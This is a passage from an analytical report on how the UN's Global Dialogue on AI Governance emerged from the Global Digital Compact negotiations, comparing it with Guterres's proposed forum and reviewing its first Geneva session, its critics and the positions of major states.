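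The last two functions, spotting new problems and setting priorities, are the hardest to trace. The high-level review is supposed to "identify emerging opportunities and challenges", but it can do so only when it meets. The zero draft invited people to use the IGF mainly for the Compact's commitments on internet governance. From revision 1 on, the co-facilitators invited the IGF to run an annual policy track on the entire Compact, close to what the IGF had proposed in 2023.

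By revision 2 of the United Nations text, the follow-up section also gave reviewing or tracking roles to the High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, the UN's Economic and Social Council, the Human Rights Council and the CSTD. All of these bodies already existed, so the critics of duplication had largely won. But follow-up to the Compact was now as scattered as the discussions Guterres had wanted a hub to connect.

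### How the AI meeting became the Global Dialogue

The AI meeting, the part of the follow-up that most resembles the forum, had no text until April 2024. The AI section in the February outline was a placeholder because states were negotiating a separate General Assembly resolution on AI.

In the zero draft, the co-facilitators proposed "an annual global dialogue on AI governance". It would bring together experts from civil society, universities, the technical community, companies and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. They would try to make different countries' rules and safety frameworks compatible, promote standards for non-military AI safety and share what had worked. The co-facilitators listed the technical community as a separate group, which Guterres had not done for his forum.

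Six weeks later the dialogue had become an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", which Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) listed among the main changes. The group would consist of government experts on AI safety and governance and meet once a year alongside other UN events. Companies and campaigners were no longer members but would support the group's work through other meetings, such as ITU's AI for Good summit.

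The co-facilitators restored the word "dialogue" in June, but the participants were still governments. Revision 2 describes an "Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance that brings together Member States", informed by the scientific panel's reports and by "inputs" from others. The dialogue is now meant to build shared understandings and best practices, and its description no longer mentions safety frameworks or safety standards.

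States settled on broader participation in September. The adopted Compact provides for a Global Dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", held in the margins of existing UN meetings. It drops the word "annual" from the name and no longer lists the stakeholders. Omitting the list avoided a repeat of the argument over tripartite seats but left the question of who would take part to later negotiations. The third revision of the text had limited the whole Compact to "the non-military domain", a restriction earlier drafts had applied only to particular passages, including those on AI.

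These changes make it hard to describe the Dialogue as simply a continuation of the forum. Guterres had assigned AI to a separate advisory body that would have contributed to the forum's work. The Dialogue took the forum's format, a recurring discussion where regulators share their experience, and applied it only to AI. Governments then disagreed about whether companies and civil society should take part, as they long had over internet policy.

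### The December 2025 review of the WSIS

The drafts all left the question of how the Compact would fit with the older WSIS process to that process's 20-year review. The General Assembly completed the review on 17 December 2025 and adopted the outcome by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. This is the most important decision for the old dispute, because the IGF's mandate no longer needs renewing, which removes one of the worries about a rival forum. The document also calls the IGF the "primary multi-stakeholder platform" for discussing internet governance and asks for annual reports to the CSTD on how the IGF is improving its working methods.

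The EU and the G77 and China, usually on opposite sides, both supported the permanent mandate. The G77 and China asked states to strengthen existing bodies rather than replace them, according to CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*. The two sides still disagreed about the role of governments. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that late in the talks states discussed creating a governmental segment within the IGF, which raised questions about the forum's openness. They compromised on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part.

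Commenting on the Compact, the G77 and China complained that new institutions and initiatives had created overlapping mandates. The EU had already asked for "clear and robust links" between the two processes in April 2024, in its *Statement on behalf of the EU and its Member States* (2024). The General Assembly responded by asking the UN Group on the Information Society, a network of UN agencies with ITU as its secretariat, to present a joint road map to the CSTD in 2026. ITU quotes the Assembly as asking for "a unified, resource-efficient approach to digital cooperation that avoids duplication".

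This gives the coordinating job, at least on paper, to agencies that were already doing some of it, roughly as Esterhuysen had wanted. In 2027 the General Assembly will also consider a report on progress towards the Compact's goals and their links to the WSIS, according to the RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states. The high-level review is due during the session that starts that September.

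The Assembly also asked a UN working group to map the UN's training programmes on AI, fill the gaps and report to the first AI Dialogue in 2026. One suggested way to fill them was a fellowship for government officials, similar to the fellowships in Guterres's brief.

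## How does the Global Dialogue on AI Governance compare with the forum?

Like the forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society compare what they are doing. But it covers only AI, and it does not check whether states keep the Compact's commitments. The UN General Assembly set its terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

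| | Forum (proposed in 2023) | Dialogue (resolution 79/325) |
|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Secretary-General, at the request of the Summit of the Future | General Assembly, whose president appoints two co-chairs for each session |
| Scope | The whole Compact | AI outside the military |
| Length and place | Once a year, length and venue unspecified | Once a year for up to two days, beside existing UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York |
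| Agenda | Prepared with an advisory group of state, UN and non-state members | Co-chairs choose the main topics |
| Evidence | Secretariat's annual progress report and an online platform | Scientific Panel's annual report |
| Participants | Governments, private sector, civil society | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Outputs | Maps, charts and short policy notes | Co-chairs' summary, plus "common understandings" among governments in 2027 |
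| Money | Possible trust fund, no sum named | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Expiry | None mentioned | No fixed date, but the Assembly may decide on continuation at the high-level review |

### Control, evidence and money

The two mandates are closer than the table suggests. Guterres wanted the Summit of the Future to authorise the forum, and states adopted that summit's outcome as a General Assembly resolution, which is also how they set up the Dialogue. The bigger difference is who runs them. The Secretary-General would have convened the forum, while two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, run the Dialogue and write its summary. Alexander objected in 2023 that the forum put governments in control, but on paper the Dialogue gives them more control than the forum would have.

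The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The report they present at the Dialogue each year must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It is probably better evidence about AI than the Secretariat could have produced for the forum. But the Secretariat would also have tracked who was carrying out the Compact, and the Panel doesn't track whether governments keep the AI commitments they made in 2024.

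The Dialogue has no budget of its own. The Assembly encourages states, foundations and companies to contribute, for instance by paying for people from developing countries to travel. Donors must disclose their contributions publicly, but the Assembly provided no other safeguard for cases where an AI company helps pay for a meeting on AI governance.

It is unclear how long the Dialogue will last. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a private discussion of that summer's AI meetings, held by several think tanks in July 2026, where participants said that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. This is stricter than the Assembly's decision, which established annual meetings, named venues only for 2026 and 2027, and said that the Assembly "may" decide on continuation at the high-level review. If the review passed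 without a decision, supporters could argue that the mandate still stood, but they would have no host conference for 2028.

### Common understandings

States went further in one respect than Guterres, whose forum would not have negotiated anything. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the high-level review of the Compact.

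The Assembly did not define what a common understanding is. It could be a page of shared priorities or something close to a declaration, and there is no fallback if governments fail to agree. The timing is also uncertain. The co-chairs have to take into account "the summaries of the previous Dialogues". Only one Dialogue comes before the second, in May 2027, so the plural suggests that consultations could continue after that meeting. That would leave about four months before the Assembly session that includes the review opens in September.

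The Global Dialogue partly restores, for AI only, the negotiated declaration that the co-facilitators had cut from the Compact. Companies and civil society can contribute, but the agreement is between governments only.

### The first session

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Over 1,000 organisations from outside national governments also took part. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 4,200. That figure may include people who registered but did not attend, since Gill told the opening session that more than 4,000 had registered.

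The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to a UN (2026) notice. They sorted the seven topics in the resolution into four themes: opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

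Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, presented the Panel's preliminary report, which its members had written in about six weeks. The Panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. Bengio told delegates that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions. He also reminded them that the Panel had made no policy recommendations and that making them was the delegates' job.

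They had little time to start on it. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". Such statements took up much of the first morning. Ministers had three minutes each before their microphones switched off, and the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene* breaks off in the middle of several speeches. The Dialogue also included thematic discussions, and a session on the second afternoon, called "Dialogue of Dialogues", covered how existing AI initiatives fit together.

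In his speech, Guterres asked for common methods of testing the most advanced systems and for an AI Child Safety Pledge by companies. He also promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. In 2023 he had suggested a fund for research on existential risks, but the new one would pay for skills, data and computing power. This is much closer to what developing countries have been asking for.

### Four areas of convergence

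The co-chairs released an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide who benefits, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
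- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring existing efforts closer together.

Delegations would probably object to little of this. Safety was one of the four themes and the top priority of most groups outside government, yet none of the four areas is about testing or controlling advanced AI. The co-chairs also conceded that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026), which cover most of what governments would need to settle.

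Even the agreement on human rights is doubtful. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the G77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law, and the analysis concludes that countries are divided on the subject. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a Uruguayan diplomat also delivered the G77 statement, and Qatar and Botswana, both members of the group, endorsed human rights in their own speeches. The omission more likely reflects the group's priorities than opposition to human rights. But the G77 and China often negotiate as a bloc, so the omission still matters for the common understandings.

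### What participants and critics thought

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the session as a beginning. They wanted human rights assessments before companies release an AI system, and bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance. They also wanted AI's environmental damage to be a priority in 2027.

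The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role and that there were few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, confirmation for everyone placed on a speakers' list, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people who couldn't get a turn to speak to contribute.

The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry, held its own meeting in Geneva right after the Dialogue. Its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants asked for more transparency about how the agenda and submissions are shaped. The request is fair, since the resolution lets two ambassadors pick the topics without requiring them to explain their choices.

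Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, give the most critical assessment in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They praised the consultations, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they thought the Dialogue treated more access to AI as good in itself and rarely named the companies and governments responsible for harm. They also saw no way for its discussions to lead to enforceable commitments, and argued that researchers and campaigners had long since documented many of the harms.

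Aneja and Gupta's point about access conflicts with the EJIL analysis, which identifies access to AI as the one theme on which the Dialogue could produce real commitments. The co-chairs had already moved closer to the critics' position by asking for capacity "not access alone". Aneja and Gupta also regretted that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance was largely missing. States had excluded warfare in the resolution, though Guterres still spoke about autonomous weapons. The criticism holds for surveillance, which the resolution does not exclude.

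One of their remedies is a "hub-and-spoke structure", the same term Guterres used for the forum. His spokes were existing institutions such as the IGF, while theirs would be regular, funded regional meetings with a mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities. These would give poorer countries more influence than the occasional regional consultations in his plan.

### The United States, China, the EU and the G77

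No state forced a vote on the resolution in 2025, but the United States played only a limited part in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, it sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Aneja and Gupta accurately call the American role "peripheral", though their word "absence" is too strong. The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, its own partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. El Salvador joined Pax Silica weeks before co-chairing the Dialogue.

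China's industry minister told the session that his country had consistently supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance, and invited delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month. In 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively to be based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The organisation could compete with the UN process, which China also backs.

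The EU put more weight on science and open participation. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called the presence of all stakeholders an "essential precondition" for the Dialogue's relevance and asked that the Panel work free of outside pressure. Spain, an EU member, and Costa Rica had led the 2025 negotiations.

The Group of 77 and China wanted the Dialogue to be more intergovernmental. In January 2026 they asked for inclusive discussions on a "strong intergovernmental foundation", and said this should guide the Dialogue's format, location and participation. They also asked for money and technology transfer from developed countries. In Geneva they said the Dialogue should also connect discussion with implementation. This is a milder form of the old argument over multilateral and multi-stakeholder governance, because both sides accept that governments and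 others will take part.

### Do the objections of 2023 return?

Duplication is, if anything, a bigger problem now. ITU's AI for Good summit opened in Geneva on the Dialogue's second day, and the WSIS Forum ran all that week. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds the G7, the OECD and the series of AI summits that began in Britain to the list of overlapping venues. Switzerland will host the next summit in that series in Geneva from 21 June 2027, seven weeks after the second Dialogue.

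Even so, the objection is weaker against the Dialogue than it was against the forum. The G7 and the OECD leave out most countries, while every UN member can attend the Dialogue on equal terms. The IGF now has a permanent mandate, so a new meeting threatens it less. In 2023 civil society groups defended the IGF as the alternative to the forum, but in 2026 the five coalitions urged the Dialogue's co-chairs to go to the IGF and use it to develop their agenda. Kenya's minister wanted the Dialogue to build on the IGF and the AI summits.

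The UN's own work also needs better coordination. The map of AI training that the General Assembly had requested was ready for the Dialogue. In the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official reported that the map covered 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and that only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. Guterres had little evidence of this kind when he complained about fragmentation in 2023.

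The dispute over the technical community has faded. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists that community separately from civil society, as the engineers had wanted. But participants still have unequal standing. Governments have their own high-level segment, and only they will agree on the common understandings. A campaigner who gets three minutes to speak has no way to object to the wording of a text that diplomats settle elsewhere.

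### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. Critics of the forum had objected to New York as a venue. Alternating with Geneva partly addresses this objection, but the New York session has the most to negotiate. Visas may also be harder to get there because the United States decides who enters the country, and the coalitions were already asking for help with visas after Geneva.

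Gill, who had been the forum's main champion, said in July that his office would take over the coordination from ITU and UNESCO for 2027. He told delegates that the Dialogue "cannot be just one or two iterations". Guterres will have left by 2027, and the new Secretary-General will inherit both the Dialogue and the review. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical.

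On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), so it has a large stake in the industry. In November the Center on International Cooperation said the co-chairs were still shaping their plans and suggested that they use the Panel's work to choose themes. Before its next annual report, the Panel is due to publish shorter papers on the environment, child safety and effective forms of governance. Child safety looks like the easiest subject for a common understanding, since the co-chairs' summary, Guterres and the EU all singled it out.
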